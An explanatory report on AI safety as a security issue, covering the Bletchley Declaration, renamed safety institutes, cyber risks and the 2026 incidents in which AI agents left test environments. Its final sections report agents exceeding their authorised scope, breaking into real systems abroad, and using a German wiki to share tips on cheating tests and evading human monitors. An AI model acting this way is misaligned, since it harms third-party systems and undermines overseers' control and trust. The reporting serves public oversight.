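# AI safety as a national and international security issue, and the role of dialogue between governments

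## What does it mean to call AI safety a security issue?

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether from misuse, faults in the system, or a loss of human control over it. Researchers in universities and companies began this work, and for years governments mostly left it to them. Since 2023, governments have come to treat part of it as a security matter, alongside cyberattacks and weapons proliferation. Calling it a security issue changes which officials do the work, how much they can publish, and which foreign governments they feel able to discuss it with.

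The concern centres on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one system can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a letter, whereas an older program could do only one of these. A small number of companies build such systems, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, applies the word "frontier" to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and includes some narrower systems that could cause harm. A model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 may no longer count, but it can still do any harm it could do then.

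### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

The simplest case is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to help do harm. In late November 2026, attackers struck the computer systems of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. The investigation was still going on, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham thought the attack's speed and nature pointed to AI tools, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

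In a malfunction, nobody intends the harm. The system gets something wrong, and people act on the error. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026*, a short official summary of a much longer scientific review, gives the modest example of an AI system that provides misleading information. The consequences can range from a wrong date in a school essay to a war started over a misread radar screen, depending on who relies on the information.

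Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. This could happen if an AI system does the research that produces its own successor, that system produces the next, and the people nominally in charge no longer understand the results well enough to spot a fault or undo it. Burnham was referring to this process, called recursive self-improvement, when he warned of a "dangerous tipping point" in November 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier AI and advises ministers, warned the same month that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute's warning concerns this lack of proof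 and does not predict that control will fail.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific review that the Australian page summarises, sorts the risks differently. It treats loss of control as one type of malfunction and adds a category of systemic risks, such as damage to labour markets and to people's autonomy. Security officials have a good reason to separate loss of control from ordinary faults, however. The usual remedy for a faulty product is to withdraw and repair it, which works only if somebody can still switch the product off. Job losses may turn out to matter more than any of these risks, but economic ministries are responsible for them.

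### A product, a threat and a problem between states

A regulator would treat an AI model that is unusually good at finding software flaws as a product. The regulator would want to know whether the company tested the model before selling it, whether it warned customers, and who pays if something breaks. The regulator's tools are published rules, inspections, fines and courts, which work because the company is within its jurisdiction and can contest decisions publicly.

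A security agency treats the same model as a capability that an enemy may also have. Its staff ask which hospitals and power stations run the flawed software, who else has access to the model, and how long the repairs will take. To answer these questions, they need secret intelligence and people who can test the model themselves. They will often want to keep the results secret, because a published list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers.

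The flawed software also runs in other countries, and a developer abroad may release an equally capable model next month. A foreign ministry cannot fine anyone for this, so it can only ask other governments to agree to common standards, to warnings, or to limits that each side can check.

These three jobs call for different institutions because they conflict. A regulator's need for openness clashes with a security agency's need for secrecy, and a diplomat may have to share with a rival what the security agency would rather hide. A single body doing all three jobs would probably do one at the expense of the others. Burnham's government has been pursuing several at once. In a statement of 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office set out a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI through the G20 group of large economies. The statement also covered two measures already under way: a bill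 with tougher cyber security rules for essential services, and another £500 million in the Budget for work that includes testing frontier AI and defending public services. The bill regulates the likely victims of an attack, such as energy and water suppliers, but not the AI models themselves.

### From Bletchley to the renamed institutes

Governments took up the international side of the subject first. In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's declaration, as did the European Union. The signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

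The Bletchley Declaration calls many of the risks from AI "inherently international in nature" and concludes that countries can deal with them best by working together. It doesn't argue for the claim that the risks are international or for the inference that cooperation is the best response. A risk can cross borders and still be best handled by one state acting alone, either where the risk starts or where it causes harm. Whether cooperation adds anything depends on what each government can do without it.

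The signatories also promised little. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write their own policies, accepting that these might differ from country to country. They set no limits on AI development and created no way to check on one another. The phrase "national security" does not appear in the text. The declaration did get the United States and China to describe the danger in the same words. It also led to the review by Bengio and colleagues, whose 2026 edition drew on an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The published list of nominators includes China but not the United States.

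Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the same summit. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of defence and foreign policy officials. In its press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and gain a team on criminal misuse, but would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

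Kyle said the institute's work "won't change" under the new name, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. eWeek, a technology news site, called the change a significant departure, because the institute's stated goal in 2023 had been to explore all the risks, including social harms. Both accounts can be largely true, because the institute kept its core work while the government moved some social harms out of its remit. In a written statement ten days after Munich, which the UK Parliament published as *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle explained that other parts of his department dealt with bias and discrimination. The press release had concentrated on criminals and hostile states, but Kyle wrote in the statement that risks might also come "from the models themselves" and that the country could not ignore them. Loss of control therefore remained part of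 what Britain meant by security.

The American renaming followed on 3 June 2025, with a different tone, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the American AI Safety Institute its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center was to help industry develop voluntary standards, test American and foreign systems for national security dangers, look for hidden weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

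Carvao (2025), in an opinion article a month later, interpreted the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. The list of tasks supports much of that reading, especially the instruction to ensure American dominance of international standards. But the center also kept the job of testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, which is similar to the work of its British counterpart. The two differ most clearly on loss of control. Lutnick's department told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and in mid-2025 the evidence for loss of control came mostly from experiments and argument, so it did not easily count as a demonstrable risk.

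Neither government mentioned talks with rivals when it explained the new name it had chosen. Kyle wrote about sharing research with allies and "the democratic world rallying together", and Lutnick's department wrote about adversaries. Less than two years earlier, both countries had signed a joint text with China. Security policy brought money, laboratories and ministers' attention to AI safety, along with a habit of dividing the world into friends and opponents.

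The American center has since changed its name again. Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 is titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" (Friesen, 2024, *What is Super Intelligence?*, a NASA page updated after the order). In it, President Donald Trump directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By October the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (Reuters, 2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). It still evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities.

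Researchers and companies generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that surpasses human abilities, but American officials now use "SI" for AI in general. The center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, asked for comments on its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about how much more people can do with the help of AI than without it. A foreign official who took "SI" in the title to mean superhuman AI would badly misjudge what the Americans were testing.

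### From first contact to treaty

Clearing up such a misunderstanding is one of the more modest uses of talks between governments, and it falls far short of a treaty. Several kinds of arrangement lie between the two, each requiring more of governments than the last.

| Step | What governments do | What it could look like for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Officials meet regularly and exchange views, and neither side binds itself | Each side explains what it would count as a serious AI incident |
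| Incident channel | They agree on a line for telling each other quickly about a serious AI incident | One government warns another that an AI system on its soil is attacking networks abroad |
| Confidence-building measure | One or both take a voluntary step, such as notification or a visit, to reduce mistrust and misreading | A government invites foreign specialists to see how it tests models |
| Political commitment | Leaders make a public promise without legal force | The Bletchley Declaration |
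| Verified agreement | They accept obligations along with ways to check that the others keep them | A limit on some kind of AI development, with inspections of data centres |

Governments need not take these steps in order. The Bletchley signatories made a political commitment without first setting up an incident channel. A treaty is not necessarily the last step either, because it can bind its parties in law without giving them a way to check whether others are cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspection system. Verification is harder than making a legal commitment, and for AI it raises technical as well as political questions, because software is easier to copy and hide than a missile.

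Who takes part in the talks also matters. Diplomats call talks among officials Track 1. In Track 1.5, officials and outside experts meet together, with the officials often attending in a personal capacity. Track 2 involves only outside experts, usually academics, retired officials or people from companies. A serving official can commit a government but has to stay within instructions. A retired general or a university scientist can't commit a government, but can suggest an idea that no ministry would put in writing, and nobody at home has to defend it if it goes badly. However, a proposal from a Track 2 meeting has no effect unless someone takes it to people with the power to act on it.

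The case for governments to talk to one another about AI safety rests partly on two claims, either of which could be wrong. The first is that the risks cross borders, so a country with excellent rules at home remains exposed to what happens elsewhere. If a state could protect itself well enough by strengthening its own defences, it would have much less reason to negotiate. The second is that governments need technical expertise of their own. They could rely on what companies tell them, as they do with many products, but then a minister could neither judge a company's assurances nor know what to ask of another country.

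The last claim is that talks can do some good before any agreement is possible. Sceptics raise the serious objection that a rival may use talks to buy time or gather intelligence, and that a government may hold them mainly to look busy. The claim holds only if talks produce something the two sides would otherwise lack, such as a working telephone line, a shared definition, or a tested inspection method that is ready when the politics change.

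## Why do governments treat frontier AI as a threat to national security?

Governments pay for tests of AI models and discuss the models with one another because officials think frontier AI could damage the state. They worry that AI systems will help attackers, that spies or criminals will steal the models, that public services and armed forces will depend on systems that then fail, and that people will lose control of AI as it takes over AI research.

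The evidence for these four dangers is uneven, though ministers often mention them together. Some of it is measurement, from tests or counts of events. Some is inference, in which officials reason from what a model can do, or from the traces an intruder left, to a harm or a cause that nobody observed. The rest is forecast. A forecast can be a good reason to act, as it is when building flood defences, but a government that presents one as a measurement will lose credibility if it turns out wrong.

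### Help for attackers

To break into a large organisation, a hacker has to find an exposed computer, find a flaw in its software, write code to exploit the flaw, and then move between machines until they find something worth stealing or damaging. Few people could do all of this well, which protected everyone else. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned that AI models were becoming capable of work that used to require this rare expertise.

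In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, the success rate of AI models on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time. The institute tracks the length of the cyber tasks that AI can finish without human direction. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported that the doubling time for this length had fallen from eight months to under five by February 2026. At the newer rate, the length grows more than fivefold in a year, compared with a little under threefold at the earlier rate.

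Such tests measure a model's skill against targets the testers chose, not the damage it could cause. One test, described in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, so the results do not by themselves show that a more skilful model makes a country less secure.

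Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on cyber defence, received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave this figure to a committee of MPs, according to a transcript by one of its members, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). However, the figure counts reports, and part of the increase may come from people looking harder for the use of AI and from victims being more likely to report it when everyone is talking about it.

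The NCSC also stressed that the attackers were not exploiting novel weaknesses. If that is right, AI has so far led to more attacks through known weaknesses, and installing software updates still works as a defence. In a forecast reported by The Straits Times, the centre told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years.

Much of the science behind biological weapons is in textbooks, but experiments fail for reasons that only experienced people recognise and beginners cannot easily look up. An AI system that can read a description of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong could take the place of an experienced colleague. The UK government reported that by 2025 AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at lab work that would previously have been beyond them.

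The finding about lab work matters more than the test scores because it concerns what people can do in practice. But completing a lab task is a small part of building a weapon. An attacker would still need materials, equipment, time to work undetected and a way to spread the agent. The institute has measured how much AI helps with the science, but an attack using that help is still a forecast.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

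On Thursday 26 November 2026, an intrusion at the Department for Work and Pensions led the British government to take online benefit and pension services down as a precaution. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials attributed the attack to AI with different degrees of certainty. On 30 November, Prime Minister Burnham first told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity pointed to the use of AI tools, then said in the same answer that "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". His office wrote that day only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI had been used.

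Burnham did not say what the attack involved, or whether it was conducted by human hackers using AI as an assistant or by an AI agent, a system that carries out a long series of steps on its own. The authorities had not yet determined who was behind it, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

The attribution to AI is therefore an inference from the pace and pattern of the intrusion. It may well be correct, but hackers have long used ordinary scripts that also work faster than any person can type, and investigators had had only four days. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause. Until investigators report their findings, his office's cautious wording is a better guide than his word "confirming".

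The damage is easier to establish. The online platform for universal credit, a benefit millions of people use, was down for six days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026). On 2 December, people still could not use the online services for pensions or personal independence payment, a disability benefit. The department kept paying benefits and pensions, and its Jobcentres and phone lines stayed open.

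The episode also exposed a gap in the government's cyber security bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours but did not clearly cover the government's own services. After the attack, the Prime Minister's Office promised an amendment committing ministers to review whether it should. Burnham also asked for a rapid check of every department's cyber defences. Both steps would make sense even if the investigators found that the intruders had not used AI.

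### Theft of the models

A trained AI model is a set of files containing its parameters, a very large set of numbers that the developer spent a great deal of money computing. Copying the files costs almost nothing. A thief could run the model on private computers, where the developer could not close accounts or watch for suspicious requests, and could retrain it to stop refusing dangerous ones. A hostile state that stole a model would also gain a capability its rival had taken years to build. Theft yields the model itself rather than the imitation produced by distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

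Thieves may also want the research behind the models. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that poor security could let them steal a company's discoveries about how to train AI and put those to harmful use, even if the company never built or released a dangerous model. Such a discovery may fit on a page or in an employee's memory, which makes it harder to guard than the model's files.

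The case for worrying about theft is mostly inference. Intelligence services steal valuable technology, and frontier models are valuable. A stolen model would also be hard to recover. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and soon afterwards somebody posted the files publicly online. This was a leak rather than espionage, and LLaMA was weak by 2026 standards, but Meta had no way to recall the copies.

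Secrecy inside the companies makes the danger harder to assess. Companies now use their strongest models internally for months before government testers or the public can try them, according to a letter from the AI Security Institute to Burnham, reported in *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) on the German blog ai-monitor. A thief could steal one of those models before any government knew what it could do.

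### Failure of systems that the state relies on

An AI model can harm a state even when nobody has attacked or stolen the model. A faulty model does more damage when a military command or most of a country's banks use it than when one clerk does, because the error recurs wherever they use the model, and staff who have stopped doing the work by hand may no longer notice.

The American military already relies on AI. American forces used Anthropic's Claude in Operation Epic Fury through Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) concluded that AI is now at the heart of American warfighting. That such reliance could lead to serious harm is an inference, and the extent of the harm would depend on what people could fall back on. At the Department for Work and Pensions, phone lines and Jobcentres limited the harm when the websites went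 down. A department that had closed its phone lines because an AI system answered every query would have had much less to fall back on.

A company also has some power over a government that depends on its model if it can change the model, limit its uses or withdraw it. This became an issue in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

### Loss of control and the institute's letter

In July 2026, an AI agent did more than its testers had authorised during a cyber test run by the AI Security Institute. The institute concluded that capable agents may cause harm by exceeding their authorised scope, as well as when people misuse them (Dunton, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). The people in charge could still stop that agent, but the larger worry is that AI systems will do so much of the work of building their successors that nobody will be able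 to stop them.

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), a four-page letter dated 29 November, the institute's directors warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They wrote that capabilities are advancing fast and that companies now use AI to build their next models, which some evidence indicates speeds up development. They also wrote that nobody has reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will suffice for much more capable systems. Burnham read two passages aloud to MPs on 30 November and published the letter that afternoon.

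The letter's figures on research come from the companies and from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. ai-monitor set out the main figures.

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Latest figure | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI models lead, with people supervising | Under 1% (February) | 26% | How the company divides up the work, and whether AI leads the important parts |
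| AI agents' work that an OpenAI researcher directs in one working day | About half an eight-hour day | Nearly six eight-hour days | How much of that work turns out to be useful |
| OpenAI research tasks of several hours that agents complete without human help | Not given | Nearly half | How hard the remaining tasks are |
| Speed at which models improve, as METR estimates from internal data | Normal rate taken as one | About two | How much of the increase AI caused |

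The first three figures describe activity inside a company rather than progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but this does not show that its models improve eight times as fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that many possible bottlenecks would keep overall progress from matching the company's figures on agents. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

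METR's estimate comes closest to measuring progress itself. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told MPs in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that METR had found the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the share due to AI at 80 per cent. On those numbers, Anthropic would have progressed at roughly 1.2 times the old rate without AI assistance. METR attached "substantial uncertainty" to its estimate.

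Salvaggio also doubted the estimate because Anthropic commissioned the METR report shortly before selling its shares to the public, METR has close ties to the industry it monitors, and Anthropic removed the most useful evidence before publication. These concerns don't make the estimate wrong, but they do mean that outsiders have to take a central figure partly on trust. White conceded that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

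*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study from the research group Epoch AI, tested whether AI agents could discover a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The human technique lets an AI system learn from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best agent achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gains. This is an early result, because the study compared the agents with only one human innovation.

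Owen and Bye's result and METR's could both be right, because AI agents may be very good at running experiments that people have thought of but still poor at thinking of the right experiment. In that case, AI would speed up research a good deal but could not take it over.

Partial automation is still enough to concern a government. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, gives reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up. But even a moderate speed-up could bring dangerous cyber and biological capabilities sooner and leave testers less time to measure them. The threat from ordinary attackers would then grow even if people never lost control of AI.

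The other half of the letter concerns supervision. About 30,000 AI agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, and an automated monitor has flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work. People read about 50 of these, or one in two thousand. From that sample, the company could learn whether false alarms are common, but it would probably miss a rare and serious case. Tests are also becoming less reliable, because models increasingly give signs of recognising them. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

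De Zoete and Burnikell called it "highly uncertain" how far AI would go in building AI, including whether it could do so with no human involvement, and used the same phrase about their conclusion that capabilities could outrun control. Burnham was less guarded when he told the MPs that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed this remark to the institute, but Byrne's transcript shows it as Burnham's own comment after reading from the letter. His phrase "dangerous tipping point" also implies that somebody knows roughly where the tipping point is, which the letter does not claim.

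The companies have measured how much research work AI does, and METR has inferred how much this speeds up progress, but loss of control itself is a forecast. The House of Lords Library described the ways it could happen as theoretical, with uncertain likelihood and impact. Incidents such as the one in July show that agents sometimes break their limits, which makes the forecast harder to dismiss, but they do not show how likely an irreversible loss of control is.

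### Misuse by others and instability between states

All four dangers could arise in a world with a single government. Others arise because there are many governments, and governments need to distinguish the two kinds because they call for different responses. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation that has long advised the US military, offered a useful list in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). Artificial general intelligence means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

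Two of the five problems resemble the dangers above: people without expertise could make weapons of mass destruction, and artificial entities could act with enough independence to threaten global security. The other three concern relations between states. One country might suddenly gain a "wonder weapon" that gave it a decisive military advantage. AI might also shift the balance of power more slowly, for example through economic strength. The race for advanced AI might itself make the world less stable.

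Governments can respond to misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad actors and by strengthening defences. Rival states have some reason to help each other do this, since neither Washington nor Beijing gains if a terrorist group learns to make a pathogen. But AI can also cause instability when nobody has bad intentions. If one state speeds up its AI programme because it fears that a rival will get a decisive weapon first, the rival may come to fear the same thing and speed up too, perhaps cutting back on testing to save time. Both states are then less safe, even though each acted to protect itself. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma.

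The right answer to one problem can therefore make another worse. A government that worries only about wonder weapons should try to build them first. A government that worries about instability, or about losing control of a system it built in a hurry, should want everybody to slow down. Nobody, including Mitre and Predd, can measure these risks between states in advance, so forecasts of them rest on the history of earlier arms races. But governments' beliefs about AI matter almost as much as its actual capabilities. A foreign defence ministry that read METR's estimate and concluded that American companies were about to gain a permanent lead might act on that belief even if it was wrong.

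### The case against the security framing

Critics of the security framing accept that some of these dangers are real, but they argue that putting security officials in charge of them leads to more secrecy, a narrower idea of safety, and more power for the executive.

Some secrecy is unavoidable. The AI Security Institute states that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods because the work is sensitive, and a detailed test of whether a model can help build biological weapons would be useful to someone trying to build one. But secrecy also prevents others from checking the work. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. She called the science of loss-of-control risk nascent, with no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. In a mature field,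 secret tests can apply methods that outside scientists have already criticised and improved, but this field still needs outside scientists to work out the methods.

Parliament has already faced a related problem with commercial secrecy. The Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, chaired by Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White refused on 4 December because the missing material could help other developers speed up. Replying the same day, Byrne (2026) pointed out that a company can give a committee a document in confidence, and asked for the report by 11 December. Anthropic's reason has some force, since a faster race would be dangerous. But a company or a security agency can use the same reason to withhold almost anything important about its research.

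Evidence is mixed on the charge that treating AI as a security issue narrows the risks governments consider. Britain's institute no longer covers bias or freedom of speech, but Kyle still counted the models themselves as a possible source of danger. The institute's letter to Burnham deals mainly with a risk of this kind, which can arise without a foreign enemy. A security body can therefore look beyond enemies if its instructions allow it, though one told to look for adversaries will tend to trace the problem to them.

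The worry about executive power is harder to answer. Courts and legislatures usually give governments more latitude on national security than on other matters, partly because judges and legislators cannot see the secret evidence. An administration can use that latitude against a company that displeases it. President Donald Trump has shown little interest in outside checks on AI. According to ABC News, he wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

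Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label people normally associate with suppliers that a hostile state might use for spying or sabotage. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

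In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court's majority, however, accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November. Both decisions could in principle stand because the courts applied different laws, but they give opposite impressions of what the government was doing.

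The government's argument has some merit. An army that depends on a model is vulnerable if the maker can alter it or restrict its use during a war, and Anthropic had at least shown that it wanted restrictions. But every supplier of a frontier model can influence it. If this ability alone is a security risk, the Pentagon should worry about all of its AI suppliers, and it could have addressed the risk by choosing a different supplier or writing stricter contracts. Because the designation followed a public disagreement about surveillance, it looks like punishment, and the California court concluded that the parallel designation was punishment.

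The case also supports the critics because the government used a security power against Anthropic after the company had asked for conditions to protect safety and civil liberties. This may discourage other developers from asking for limits of their own.

### What security bodies can do that others cannot

Defenders of the security framing reply that somebody has to test these systems and ordinary regulators are badly placed to do it. To judge whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, a tester has to know what useful help would look like, and governments rightly keep much of that knowledge secret. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues for this reason that only governments can evaluate models for national security risks. A consumer regulator could apply for security clearances and hire the specialists it needs, but that would make it something close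 to a security body.

Access to the companies is also part of the answer. Before he spoke to the MPs, Burnham discussed the risks directly with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute used companies' internal data for its letter and tests some models before release. Byrne's committee, which has a duty to scrutinise the same developments, could not obtain one report. Companies cooperate with the institute partly because they trust it with secrets, and a body that had to publish everything might learn less.

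The British institute and its American counterpart have similar security mandates but very different budgets. The British institute has over 100 technical staff, including some recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the British government has put hundreds of millions of pounds into AI testing and cyber defence combined. The American center receives only about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

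There is a good case for letting people with clearances test frontier models, but it does not show that the same officials should decide, without effective review, which companies to punish. Britain's institute can test a model and warn the prime minister, but it cannot ban the developer from government contracts. The Pentagon, by contrast, was Anthropic's customer, judged whether the company was a danger, and imposed the penalty itself. A government can separate these roles and still protect secret test methods, and it can let judges and a few legislators see the evidence in confidence.

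## How do the risks cross borders?

The Bletchley Declaration calls many AI risks international but does not explain how a decision in one country would cause harm in another. This could happen in five ways. An AI agent can act over the internet on computers abroad. A capability can spread to people in other countries. A foreign user can use a model through the cloud without having a copy. Physical harm, such as a disease, can spread across borders. And one government can mistake another country's accident for an attack and retaliate.

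### AI agents on computers abroad

During 2026, several developers and testers discovered that AI agents had left the environments meant to contain them during training or tests, and that some had then broken into other people's systems. Such an incident crosses a border when the agent's operators are in one country and the computer it enters is in another. The fullest accounts come from the developers themselves, in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Most of the detail on the other cases comes from journalists, outside researchers and documents tabled in Australia's parliament.

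| Developer | What the agents reached, and where | How it came to light | Who learned of it, and how long that took | Across a border? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (United States) | Servers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, in July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public by 21 July, ten days after its agents got into the servers | Unknown: the servers were in four regions, and OpenAI's timeline gives no countries |
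| Anthropic (United States) | Systems of three organisations in unnamed countries, the earliest in April | Anthropic searched its old test records on 23 and 24 July | Anthropic sent notices on 27 July, roughly three months or more after the earliest intrusion, and reached two of the three | Unknown |
| Google (United States) | Systems of three companies in unnamed countries, in May | Irregular, the firm running the tests, told developers in late July; the Wall Street Journal broke the story on 18 September | Google told the three companies, on a date it did not give; the public learned after about four months | Unknown |
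| Moonshot (China) | A public page of test answers on GitHub, an American site; no private system | Frontier Security, the American firm running the test, announced it in early August | The public; there was no victim to tell | No intrusion, though the model itself had come from China |
| OpenAI (United States) | DseWiki, a German programming site that volunteers edit, in May and June | Outside researchers found the agents' posts, and Reuters reported them on 4 September | OpenAI acknowledged the case on 5 September, more than two months later; it also told the European Commission, which would not say when | Yes |
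| OpenAI (United States) | A Medicare statistics service run by the Australian government, on 19 June | OpenAI reviewed old test records and logged the incident by 12 August | OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, after 83 days | Yes |

Only the German and Australian cases certainly crossed a border, and OpenAI's agents were responsible for both. The Anthropic and Google cases may have too. Both companies had a good reason to keep their victims' names private, but naming the countries would have revealed little about the victims, and governments cannot judge the size of a cross-border problem without that information.

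Nobody at these companies chose the victims or the countries they were in. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini model was supposed to attack a fictional company, which happened to share its name with a real one. In one of Anthropic's cases, software that a Claude model had put online ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company that the model had no information about, and the model went on to enter more of that company's systems. A human spy usually chooses a target, so the target's government can ask who would want to attack it, but that question doesn't help identify the attacker when the target was hit by accident.

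In the Australian case, a task to research medical spending led an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards, to Australian systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of official emails and texts, recounts that the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body and then got into the Medicare service. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called this a hack and said in September that the agent had also written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) treated that claim with caution because OpenAI's public statement mentioned only aggregate statistics and file names. But OpenAI's email to the agency, which came out later, confirmed that the agent had created a small test file on the server and read it back.

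The damage was slight. The service exists to publish health statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's records. The slow warning was the more serious failure, and both sides contributed to it. OpenAI waited four weeks after logging the incident, then wrote to an address the public uses to report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked that inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email. Albanese then raised the delay in person with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

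OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits in which they shared tips on cheating in tests and avoiding human monitors, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page. The moderators saw the effects months before anyone told them the cause. Seetharaman and Satter made the case public for Reuters in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. OpenAI has not disclosed when it first knew, although unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks.

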